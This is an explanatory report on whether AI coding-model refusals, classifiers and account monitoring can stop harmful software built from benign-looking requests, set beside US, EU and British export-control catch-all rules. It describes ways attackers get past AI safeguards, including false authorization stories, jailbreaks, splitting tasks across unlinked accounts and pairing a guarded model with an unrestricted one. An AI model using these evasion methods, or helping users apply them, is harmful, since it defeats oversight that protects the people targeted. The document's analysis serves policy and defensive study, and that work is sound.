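# Whether model refusals can stop misuse built from individually benign coding tasks

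## Refusals and the problem of ordinary coding requests

A refusal is a language model's decision not to carry out a request. Companies that develop AI models train them to refuse some requests, such as writing ransomware or stealing passwords, and add safeguards outside the model. Misuse is hard to prevent in coding models, which write, edit and often run software on a user's instructions, because most of what goes into harmful software is ordinary. A program for spying on people and a program for selling concert tickets both have to fetch web pages, store records and display a screen. Someone who wants the spying program can ask for its parts one at a time without mentioning the whole program.

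Whether refusals can stop this depends a good deal on how much information a safeguard has when it decides. (A safeguard is any measure a developer takes against misuse, refusals included.)

### What each safeguard has to go on

The large developers run several safeguards at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about safety work on one of its GPT models, lists trained refusals, separate classifiers and detection after the fact. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes much the same arrangement for Claude.

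*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method of refusal training. Developers write a detailed policy, derive example requests from it, and train the model to refuse or flag the malicious ones. When a real request arrives, the model has the conversation so far and any attached files. It generally has no record of what the same person, or anyone else, asked in other conversations.

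Classifiers are separate models that read the user's inputs and the main model's outputs during the conversation. Anthropic's are specially prompted or fine-tuned versions of Claude, each used to detect a particular type of violation. If a classifier flags a likely request for malware, the system can give the main model extra instructions to steer its answer, or stop the answer entirely. SC Media reported that OpenAI may also pass the prompt to a less capable model. Classifiers can be very accurate, but *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard monitors treat each conversation in isolation.

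Monitoring after the fact can use more information than a decision to refuse a single request. Anthropic uses a technique it calls hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account. The company wants to catch behaviour that breaks its rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign whose individual posts are unremarkable. Its investigators also compare activity across many accounts and check it against outside reports of attacks.

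Providers ban or suspend accounts based on what the other layers find. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for business customers, says that a customer may temporarily lose access to a model once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the customer has not given each of its own users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. About 36,000 appeals followed, and 1,500 succeeded. The number of successful appeals is a poor guide to how many bans were mistaken, because appeals came to only about 3% of bans.

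A *stateless* safeguard judges only the current request or conversation. A *stateful* safeguard also considers earlier requests, from the same account or from others. Trained refusals and most classifiers are stateless, while account monitoring is stateful, but this distinction is becoming less clear. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests when a user has already raised flags, so the account's history in effect becomes a setting that changes what the model refuses.

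Every safeguard misses some misuse and flags some legitimate use. *Recall* is the share of real misuse that it catches. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign requests or conversations that it flags or blocks, and a *false refusal* is a refusal of a legitimate request. Judging a safeguard requires both rates and a rough estimate of how rare misuse is. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 conversations in a million involve misuse, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 90 of the 100 but also flags about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

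Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic accepted more false positives in exchange for fewer misses. It gave the model's cybersecurity classifiers a wide "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic's usage policy tells customers that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

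### Four routine pieces of software

Over a week, a user might ask a coding model for a web scraper that saves photographs and captions from public pages, a function that scores how alike the faces in two pictures are, a database with a name, a place and a time in each row, and a display that puts the rows on a map. Programmers build all of these routinely. Price-comparison sites scrape web pages, photo albums sort pictures by face, and delivery firms put rows from a database on a map.

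Together, the four pieces form a program that takes photographs of particular people and maps where and when they appear in public pictures. A relief organisation could use it to look for people missing after an earthquake, starting from photographs their families supplied, and a security service could use the same code to look for dissidents, starting from photographs of people at a protest. The two uses differ only in the photographs, which the user adds later on a private machine, and in what somebody does after seeing a match on the map.

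Software like this is *dual-use*, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Its *end use* is what the buyer or user will do with it. The term comes from export control, where "catch-all" rules can cover unlisted goods if the seller knows of a prohibited end use. The harmful version of the example does occur. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) include surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents.

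Anthropic's published categories for Fable 5 give some idea of how a developer sorts such parts. Web scraping is outside the scope of the cybersecurity classifiers. Identifying people from open sources counts as "low-risk dual use", a category in which the company expects to allow many requests while still blocking a large fraction. This sorting seems reasonable, but it can't be used to distinguish the relief organisation from the security service, because both need the same parts.

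Refusals face two separate difficulties when someone builds a system for finding people through ordinary coding requests. Splitting the work hides the whole program, so no single request reveals its function. The whole program is also dual-use, so recovering it would still not show whom the user meant to find. With ransomware, few innocent explanations are left once the pieces of a program that encrypts a stranger's files and demands payment are seen together. A stateful safeguard that connects all the requests may therefore be enough to identify ransomware, but not to tell whether a tracking system is meant for misuse.

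### Harmful, disguised, and benign taken alone

Some requests are harmful from their wording alone, so a safeguard can block them without inferring anything about the user. OpenAI trains models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as one for a tool to steal credentials. Anthropic puts ransomware and spyware in a "prohibited" category that Fable 5's classifiers should block regardless of who asks.

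Other harmful requests come with a false story, such as a user's claim to be a security tester working with the owner's permission. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, gave three leading models two requests for identical actions that differed only in the introductory text. All three models refused one version and complied with the other. Such stories remain a weak point. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models of 2026, accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5. Jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards, belong in the same category. In all these cases, the prohibited content is disguised but present in the request, so better safeguards can detect it. Linder and colleagues propose that safeguards ignore the story and judge the technical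 content.

Developers have made progress on disguised requests. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. People sometimes read such scores as evidence about misuse in general, but they measure only how often a model refuses help that the policy disallows, so they have no bearing on help that it allows.

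A request can also really be benign taken alone, and that case is the subject here. *Task decomposition* means dividing one project into smaller requests, none of which reveals or completes the whole. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, pin the case down with three conditions:

- The protected service refuses the harmful task when someone asks for it directly.
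- The attacker's own, weaker model cannot complete the task without that service.
- The weaker model can divide the task into two or more requests, each of which a stateless safeguard ought to allow.

The word "ought" matters in the last condition because other users make the same requests for good reasons, and blocking them would be an error. Sun and colleagues conclude that better classification of the single request cannot resolve the ambiguity. Nothing in the request is hidden, so a better classifier will only be more certain that the user is asking for, say, a map display.

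An attacker who has an unrestricted model can still benefit from a more capable, guarded one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) describes how the attacker can use the capable model for subtasks that are difficult but benign, and the weaker, unrestricted model for those that are malicious but easy. The capable model never produces a malicious output. Jones and colleagues infer that even a perfectly aligned model, one that behaves exactly as its developers intend, can enable misuse in this way.

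Brown and colleagues measure the attacker's gain as *misuse uplift*, the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with help from the strong, guarded model minus the share that the weak unrestricted model completes alone. If the weak model completes 30 tasks in 100 and the combination completes 70, the uplift is 40 percentage points. The subtraction excludes harm that the attacker could have done without the strong model.

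Judging requests by their content helps when an attacker gives a false story, but not when each request is an ordinary coding task. Linder and colleagues call their content-based framework necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker can split an operation into requests that each contribute very little to it.

### Where a purpose might show

If the harm is in the end use, a safeguard needs information about that use, which could come from the content of the request, the context the user supplies, or the account's history and identity.

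In the tracking example, the content of a request reveals the least about its purpose, unless a user is careless enough to name a database table "protesters". Context reveals more, at least when users are honest. If a user explains that the program is for finding earthquake victims, a model could give better help, perhaps by suggesting that families consent to the use of their photographs. But a liar can give the same explanation, and the model cannot check it with a relief organisation. Context can also build up unintentionally over a conversation. OpenAI's tests on violence and self-harm include conversations in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, though the conversation as a whole can make it clear.

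Evidence from the account is different, because its history could link the four requests from one week and its identity could show that it belongs to a known relief organisation. Anthropic relies on this sort of evidence for what it calls high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing, where professionals attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The company writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. For Fable 5, it expected to block such requests until it had better ways of limiting access to people it could trust. Both companies now run *verified access* programmes, which give fuller capabilities to users whose identity and work they have checked.

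All of this assumes *account linkage*, the ability to tell that several accounts or sessions are used by the same person or group. If a user asks for the scraper on one account and the face-matching function on another, neither account's history contains both requests.

Coding agents have made the question more pressing in 2026. An agent is a model that pursues a goal through many steps, running programs and checking the results, and current agents can work for hours. With an older chat assistant, a person had to divide the project, copy out each answer and fit the pieces together. An agent does much of that itself, so a single instruction can lead to hundreds of small, mostly ordinary steps. It may also run the finished program. Linder and colleagues suggest that refusal policies could distinguish between assisting a user and acting on the user's behalf, since an organisation might permit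 one and prohibit the other.

Developers have changed their rules for the same reason. OpenAI does not keep the prompts and answers of some business customers, and its existing safety checks for them judged each interaction individually. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and then discarding it is not enough. By November the requirement also covered Fable 5.2, with a temporary exception for some customers, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. That month the company opened a public beta of a system that looks for misuse spread across interactions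 while the data stays in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

False positives also do more harm in long tasks. A user loses a minute or so when a model declines one question, but stopping an agent several hours into a job can spoil the job. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

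An agent that builds a whole project in one session can see more of it than a chat assistant that answers separate questions about it. That probably helps against careless or hurried users, but a user who expects scrutiny can still build each part in a new session and combine the parts elsewhere.

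## How export controls treat ordinary goods with a suspect end use

A company that sells pumps or machine tools abroad faces much the same problem as a developer whose model writes a face-matching function. The product is ordinary, nearly every buyer wants it for ordinary reasons, and the harm depends on what a few buyers do with it. Governments have regulated such sellers for more than thirty years, so export law has fairly settled rules on some questions that AI developers are only starting to face, such as when a seller must ask what a product is for and how far it may rely on the buyer's answer.

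The US export rules are a useful example because officials have written down much of the reasoning behind them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them as the Export Administration Regulations. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that their legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover software and technology as well as physical goods, so a program can be an "item" just as a pump can.

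### Lists, users and uses

List-based controls restrict particular items. The US list describes each item by its technical properties, and whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item's place in the list and the destination country. End-user controls restrict sales to particular buyers, such as the companies on the government's Entity List. End-use controls restrict sales based on what the buyer will do with the item.

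Lists work well for items that are dangerous in themselves but less well for parts, as an example in BIS's definitions shows. Suppose a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Technologies A, B and C together let a factory make it at up to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E takes it past 400. Only D and E count as technology "required" for the controlled product, because only they are responsible for crossing the threshold, so the list doesn't cover A, B and C. This method depends on being able to identify the parts responsible for the controlled capability. In the program that finds people in public photographs, the scraper, the face matcher, the database and the map are all like A, B and C, because none of them is specifically responsible for what the program can do.

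A list can also describe software by what it does. The same definitions include "intrusion software", which is specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and which extracts data or changes how programs run. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, although attackers use them too. This approach resembles the proposal by Linder and colleagues that AI safeguards judge a request by its technical content, and both miss content that is truly ordinary.

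Catch-all controls are meant to cover that gap. *EAR Part 744*, a set of slides by BIS officials Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, defines a catch-all control as one that requires a licence for specific end uses or end users of items that would not otherwise need one. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the US government created its end-use catch-alls in the early 1990s to regulate widely available items that were useful for making missiles or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Listing every such item would have required a licence for each ordinary sale of a pump or a computer. Under a catch-all, the pump stays off the list, and the seller needs a licence only if it knows of a prohibited use or the government has told it about one.

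### The US rules by end use

The catch-all rules are in part 744 of the regulations, and the current text is online in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). In their basic form, the rules on weapons of mass destruction bar a seller from exporting *any* item subject to the regulations without a licence if the seller knows, at the time of export, that the item will be used in an activity the rules describe.

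eCFR's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* covers goods used directly or indirectly in work on nuclear explosives, in work on nuclear facilities that are not under the required international safeguards, or in a few processes, such as separating isotopes, that need a licence even where safeguards apply. The rule does not apply to exports to a group of countries that includes Japan, Britain and much of western Europe.

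For chemical and biological weapons, BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* applies to every country. It also covers whole factories for making certain chemical ingredients of weapons, but exempts some countries from that restriction.

The missile rule, eCFR's *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, covers rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres in a group of countries that includes China, Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia. It also covers rockets and drones of any range, almost anywhere, if they are meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction. A seller that knows its bearings will go into a drone in one of the listed countries needs a licence even if it cannot determine the drone's range. Elsewhere in part 744, uncertainty usually leaves a seller free to sell.

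These rules all apply to items, but eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* applies to people. A "US person" can be a citizen, a permanent resident, a US company including its foreign branches, or anyone in the United States. No such person may "support" the weapons programmes described in the rule without a licence, even if every item involved is foreign. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit the programme, so arranging finance or freight counts.

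CSET points out that this rule applies even when the software is open source or published, because the government controls what the person does rather than the information. An American who used an AI model to help develop a biological weapon would break the rule regardless of who made the model.

The military rules depend much more on the country. BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covers any item if the seller knows it is for a military use or user in Russia or Belarus. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the rule covers only a supplementary list of items, which includes some cameras, machine tools and computers. The definition of a military end user also includes the national police and most government intelligence organisations. BIS's *§ 744.22* covers every item for military-intelligence use in a group of countries that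 includes China, Russia and Iran, and names agencies such as Russia's GRU.

These rules apply unevenly to the tracking program. A US company that sold it to the Russian national police would need a licence even though none of its parts is on a list. If the buyer were the Chinese police, the military rule would apply only if the program or a part of it fell under the supplementary list. A private company tracking its critics in a friendly country would fall outside all of these rules, because they cover particular weapons and governments, not harm in general.

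BIS has amended the rules many times, but they remain in force. Its introduction to part 744 still set out each of them in September 2026.

### What counts as knowledge

Most of these rules depend on what the seller knows. The regulations define knowledge more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include both certainty about a fact and awareness of a *high probability* that it is true or will become true. Officials and courts may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate avoidance of facts. The definition also covers phrases such as "reason to know".

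The seller must be aware of something that makes the prohibited use highly probable in the particular transaction, not merely possible. Anyone who sells lasers is aware that they can be useful in weapons research, but that isn't evidence about any one buyer. If this general awareness were enough, the catch-all rules would apply to every product that could be put to a prohibited use.

The definition gives no number for "high probability". The standard has been in the export regulations since 1996, according to a compliance blog at NYU, and it matches one in US anti-bribery law, where it applies to companies that pay bribes through agents and deliberately avoid asking what the agents do. The two are comparable because in both settings a company can profit from not finding out what someone further down the chain will do.

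In 2004, BIS proposed a definition of "knowledge" that would have added a "reasonable person" standard and replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". Both changes would probably have made it easier to show that a seller knew. The proposal also offered sellers a safe harbour. The definition in force in August 2026 still used "high probability".

CSET adds that a seller who deliberately avoids the facts counts as having known them only if the export really is for one of the prohibited uses. A careless seller whose customer turns out to be honest has not exported anything for a weapons programme.

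### Red flags and the duty to ask

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, known as the "Know Your Customer" guidance, tells sellers what to do with an odd order. BIS says that the guidance does not change or interpret the regulations, so it adds no prohibitions of its own. But a seller who ignores it risks being found to have had "knowledge", which is why CSET describes it as effectively obliging sellers to look for warning signs.

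A *red flag* is an abnormal circumstance in a transaction that indicates the export may be going to an improper use, user or destination. Some of BIS's examples concern the customer's behaviour, such as paying cash for something very expensive, declining routine installation or training, or being evasive about whether the product will leave the country. Others concern orders that don't fit the facts, such as a request for 120-volt equipment from a country that uses 220 volts.

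A seller's duties depend on whether it has seen a red flag. If the information it receives contains none, it has no duty to inquire, verify or "go behind" what the customer says, unless a specific regulation requires it. It may rely on the customer's statements and repeat them in its own export documents. Once a red flag appears, the seller must check the suspicious circumstances and ask about the end use, the end user or the final destination. It must then review all the information again and decide whether the answers explain or justify the red flag.

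This rule is generous to sellers. If a customer lies consistently and the order fits the lie, the seller has no reason to doubt the customer and may ship. BIS accepts this partly to limit the burden on legitimate trade, since investigating every buyer of every ordinary product would be expensive and uncover very little.

BIS tells companies not to *self-blind*, meaning they must not cut off information that would reach them in the normal course of business. For example, a manager may not instruct sales staff to keep customers from mentioning what they want the product for. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor in enforcement. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, so a firm needs a way for salespeople to report suspicions to somebody who can act on them.

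The ban on self-blinding covers only information that would have reached the seller anyway. A seller with no red flags does not have to collect more. It is harder to tell from the text whether a business that has never kept much information about its customers is blinding itself or simply learns little in its normal course of business.

Several red flags depend on comparing an order with other information. Parts for military equipment may need no licence for the destination, but the quantity is a warning if it would be enough to service, say, a hundred vehicles and the seller knows that the country has two. Another red flag is a customer who says that equipment is not for making advanced chips when buyers use it almost exclusively for that purpose.

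BIS has also tried to deal with customers who return under a different name. If a new customer asks for a product designed for a former customer that is now on the Entity List, the seller has to resolve the suspicion that the new customer has taken over the same work. Shared senior managers or lead engineers raise the same suspicion. A building connected by a bridge or tunnel to an advanced chip factory is also a red flag. These are clues to what AI developers would call account linkage, and they are useful because a buyer cannot change them as easily as a name. For example, a company that can register a new subsidiary in a week still needs the machine that fits its old production line.

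### A bakery orders lasers

One of the red flags in the guidance is a product whose capabilities do not fit the buyer's line of business, and BIS's example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. The example is only a sentence long, but the rest of the guidance makes it possible to follow the order through. (The details below are invented.)

Suppose no control list requires a licence to ship the lasers to the bakery's country, and neither the bakery nor its owner is on the Entity List. A seller that checked only the item and the names would ship the order. But a bakery ordering lasers is a red flag, so the seller has to ask what they are for. It can no longer rely on a line in the order form that reads "for commercial use" alone.

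The bakery might reply that it is starting a side business in engraved cake moulds. It sends the lease for a workshop and a quote for a ventilation system, and asks for the installation and training that normally come with the lasers. The seller compares this with the order. If the type and number of lasers suit mould engraving, the explanation accounts for the red flag and the seller may proceed. The guidance does not require the seller to prove that the bakery is honest.

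The owner's reply could also raise more suspicion. The owner could be unable to say what power the lasers need, decline installation, and ask for delivery to a freight forwarder. Each of these is a separate red flag on BIS's list, and the original one remains unexplained. If the seller ships anyway and the lasers go to a weapons laboratory, BIS may treat the seller as having known they would. Under the guidance, the seller should either drop the sale or submit all the relevant information to BIS and wait.

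To put the sale before BIS, the seller would usually apply for a licence. Under BIS's *Part 748*, the applicant must disclose the names and addresses of all parties to the transaction. If BIS suspected a nuclear use, it would consider, among other things, whether the lasers are appropriate for the stated use and whether that use is appropriate for a bakery. It would also consider whether the buyer had ever engaged in clandestine procurement, and what intelligence the government had on the importing country's nuclear activities. The seller could not have checked most of this. The seller could instead ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether it needs a licence or is likely to get one, but a favourable opinion does not bind BIS to grant the licence later.

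A seller that cannot explain an order does not have to refuse it, because somebody with more information can make the decision. The arrangement still depends on the buyer making a mistake. A front company that called itself a machine shop would have raised no red flag by ordering lasers. If it also bought one laser from each of five suppliers, no supplier would see the total. The duty to ask arises from information that comes to a particular firm, so no seller has to piece together information spread across several sellers.

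### When the government makes the judgement

Governments sometimes have information that sellers lack, from intelligence, earlier licence applications or reports from other companies. The US rules therefore let BIS tell a seller that it needs a licence, in what officials call an "is informed" notice. The notice can cover a specific export, or specified items going to a certain end user, when BIS sees an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, one of the prohibited activities.

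Before the notice arrives, the seller has to decide whether it is aware of a high probability of a prohibited use. Afterwards, it needs a licence whatever it believes about the customer. The government's threshold for sending a notice, an unacceptable risk, also seems lower than the seller's, since a risk can be unacceptable without being highly probable if the possible result is a nuclear weapon. The wording for the activities of US persons is weaker still and allows BIS to require a licence because an activity "could involve" prohibited support.

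A notice can stop a lawful sale without proof of wrongdoing, so the rules limit who may issue one. Under the weapons rules, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give specific notice or direct others to give it. The notice may be oral, but a signed written version must follow within two working days. If the goods are already in transit when the notice arrives, the seller needs a licence to proceed any further with the transaction.

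Under the weapons rules, the rule on US persons and the rule on military end uses, a seller that has knowledge of a restricted end use needs a licence even if BIS has not sent it a notice.

BIS can also notify everyone at once. Tongele and colleagues count the Entity List and the Unverified List as public forms of notice. BIS puts a foreign company on the Unverified List when it cannot complete a check on how the company is using US goods, for instance because nobody can find the company or its government will not cooperate. An exporter must then get a statement from the company about the end use, the end user and the company's willingness to accept a check. This middle course seems well suited to buyers the government has doubts about but no evidence against.

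A notice addressed to everybody can work much like a new regulation. In October 2022 BIS used its "could involve" power to restrict what US persons may do to support advanced chip production in China. Some of these restrictions now apply even when the person does not know whether a chip factory does advanced work, and for certain chipmaking equipment they apply regardless of the end use. At that point the control is close to a list again, because the government has concluded that asking sellers about purpose is not enough.

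### How the European and British standards differ

The European Union's catch-all rules are in Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021. Article 4 covers unlisted items for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them, for military use in countries under an arms embargo, and for use in military goods exported without permission. The rules differ depending on whether a government told the exporter about such a use or the exporter found out independently.

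If a national authority has *informed* an exporter that the items are or may be intended for one of these uses, the exporter needs a licence, much as with a US notice. If the exporter is *aware* that the items are intended for such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. A member state may also require a licence by law when the exporter only has *grounds to suspect* such a use, so the threshold can differ between member states.

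The EU's term "aware" is narrower than the US term "knowledge". In guidelines from October 2024, the European Commission explained "aware" as having positive knowledge of the intended misuse. A possible risk is not enough, though exporters are still expected to take steps to find out. An exporter who thinks a weapons use is highly probable, but isn't sure, is more clearly covered by US controls than by those of an EU country that has not adopted the "grounds to suspect" standard.

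Article 5 comes closest to the tracking program because it concerns human rights rather than weapons. It covers unlisted *cyber-surveillance items*, products specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The prohibited end uses are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter needs a licence if the authority has informed it of such a use, and must notify the authority if it knows of one from its own due diligence.

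Whether software is covered depends heavily on the words "specially designed". Under the Commission's guidelines, facial-recognition software has many other uses and does not automatically count, though software that analyses stored video may count in some circumstances. A finished program for covertly finding people in public photographs could perhaps meet the definition, but a web scraper or a map display could not. A supplier who sold the four parts separately would therefore probably never come under Article 5, while a supplier of the whole program would have to find out who was going to use it.

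Britain's rules are stricter about suspected misuse but less developed on surveillance. Under the Export Control Order 2008, an exporter with grounds to suspect that goods are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction needs a licence, unless it has made all reasonable enquiries about their proposed use and is satisfied that they will not be used that way. This makes legally binding roughly what the US guidance recommends when a seller sees a red flag. Great Britain also kept an older EU regulation from 2009, whose provisions on being informed and aware resemble Article 4, but it has no counterpart to Article 5 on surveillance. Northern Ireland still follows the current EU regulation.

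An exporter uneasy about a customer would therefore respond differently in each place. In the United States, it would ask whether anything about the transaction was abnormal enough to be a red flag. In Britain, if the worry concerned weapons of mass destruction, it would have to make enquiries until it was satisfied or apply for a licence. In much of the EU, it might have no duty to report until its suspicion became awareness.

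### Computing power for training AI models

US officials have applied the catch-all rules to the computing power behind AI models, but not to the answers a finished model gives. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The existing rules may require a licence when someone has knowledge that a model will serve such a use.

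The statement describes three activities that could need a licence. The first is exporting advanced chips to a company, such as a foreign data-centre operator, that will train models for parties headquartered in those countries. The second is changing the use of chips that such an operator already has, so a sale that was innocent at the time can lead to a licence requirement later. The third is a US person providing any support or service for the training, which can include renting out computing power without shipping anything.

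The BIS statement is unclear about whether the licence requirement depends on the model's end use. Its opening requires knowledge that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence use, but its descriptions of the three activities mention only knowledge that the training is for a party headquartered in one of the countries. The narrower reading, which requires knowledge of the end use, seems better. On that reading, the statement does not require a licence for a cloud company that helps a Chinese retailer train a model to recommend shoes, though a cautious company might not want to rely on this. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), described the continuing risk for service providers in terms of the broader reading. It also argued that the guidance itself gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger licence requirements, even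 though it is not a regulation.

On the same day, BIS published red flags for advanced chips. One is a customer who gives only a residential address for an order far too large for personal use. Another is a data-centre company that cannot affirm that it has the infrastructure to run what it is buying. A third is a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its own customers are headquartered outside China. In this last case, BIS expects the seller to look into its customer's customers, which goes further than the general guidance usually does.

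The general guidance has its own red flag for cloud companies that help foreign customers train the most advanced AI models. This red flag refers to a category of model weights from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's controls and would replace them, but the category was still in the published regulations a year later. The May 2025 statement relies on the rules about support by US persons and about military intelligence, which do not depend on the Diffusion Rule and remained in force.

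BIS also warned that it may put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the company has broken no rule. A supplier would then face a restriction based on who the customer is, and would no longer have to work out what the customer intends.

Before the statement, CSET had argued that the catch-alls could also cover AI models, since a US model is software or technology like any other item. If BIS believed that a foreign company's planned transfer of a US model could help somebody develop a missile, it could inform the company that the transfer needed a licence, and would probably refuse to grant one. The same analysis lists activities that export law does not cover, including work done entirely within the United States with no foreign person involved, and work on unlisted AI applications that could support a weapon, if the people doing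 it neither know this nor have been notified by BIS.

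## How well sellers have judged end use, and how far AI services resemble them

Export rules leave much of the judgement about end use to sellers. Most of the public evidence on how well they have judged it shows failures, and a good deal of that evidence comes from weapons Russia has used in Ukraine.

### Ordinary parts in Russian weapons

Investigators can take apart a downed missile and read the markings on its chips. For *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems and found at least 450 different kinds of foreign-made component. US companies made about two-thirds of them. At least 80 kinds were subject to US export controls, and many of the others may have been ordinary parts, like the chips in a washing machine.

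Manufacturers probably shipped some of these parts years before the invasion of February 2022. The United States and its allies restricted far more goods after the invasion, but the trade fell less than they had hoped. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of the goods most useful on the battlefield were about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the new restrictions. Many shipments went through traders in places like Hong Kong and Turkey.

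In September 2024 a US Senate subcommittee on investigations questioned AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments about what they had known of this. Its majority staff mainly criticised the companies for weaknesses in how they audited distributors and traced diverted chips, not for knowingly selling to Russian weapons makers. A chip maker typically sells to a distributor, which sells to a trader, which may sell to another trader, so the maker's own customer can be honest and its paperwork accurate.

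Governments can also check on goods after delivery. In a typical recent year, BIS carries out more than a thousand end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign company to see whether it exists and has the goods. That is few compared with the volume of US exports, and a successful visit shows only that the company had the goods on that day. Visits also need the host government's cooperation. After long delays to checks in China, BIS announced in October 2022 that it would put companies on the Unverified List if their government blocked a check for 60 days. China then let more visits go ahead, and in August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese companies from the list.

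BIS has modest resources for this work. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the agency was asking Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. The agency had not added a company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

None of these figures can give a success rate for end-use controls. Chips recovered from missiles show that controls failed, but they can't show how many purchases traders decided against or distributors refused. The controls may also have made Russia pay more, wait longer or accept worse parts. The evidence does show that a determined buyer with money and intermediaries can get large quantities of ordinary goods past sellers who check only their immediate customers.

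### Cadence and the customer with two names

Sellers sometimes ignore the information they need to judge end use. Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, makes software and hardware for designing computer chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties.

The customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. BIS put it on the Entity List in February 2015 because it had used US parts in supercomputers that officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. From then on, Cadence needed a licence to supply it. According to the Justice Department, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university without one, at least 56 times, under the name Central South CAD Center.

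Employees of the subsidiary knew that the two names belonged to the same customer. A few months after the listing, its head of sales told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Cadence's staff installed equipment on the university's campus. The company later transferred some of the business to Phytium, a chip designer with close ties to the university.

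The delivery address would have revealed the problem. So would a conversation with the sales team, but the people who knew most about the customer also wanted the sale. The software itself would not have revealed it, because phone makers and weapons laboratories use the same design tools, and a search of the Entity List for "Central South CAD Center" might not have either.

The legal idea of "knowledge" worked in this case, since Cadence could not defend itself by pointing to the name on the order. But the guilty plea came more than ten years after the listing, and the penalty was about 3% of one year's revenue for Cadence. The case is weak evidence about how well an honest seller can infer a hidden purpose, because the subsidiary's employees didn't have to infer it.

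### The attempt to control intrusion software

Governments have tried to regulate harmful software by describing it, and they had to pull back. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export control lists, agreed to control tools for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, as well as technology for developing it. They were worried about companies that sold spying tools to repressive governments.

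BIS proposed US rules to carry this out in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. Security researchers objected that their ordinary work involved the same information. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes code to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then sends the code to the software's maker, which may be in another country. A company under attack may need to share samples with foreign specialists within hours. The proposal could have required a licence in both cases.

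The United States renegotiated with the other members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. In October 2021 BIS published a new rule, effective the following March, which kept the tools on the control list but created a licence exception. The exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets companies send the tools to most customers without applying for a licence. It does not cover some government customers and some countries, or apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that somebody will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's authorization.

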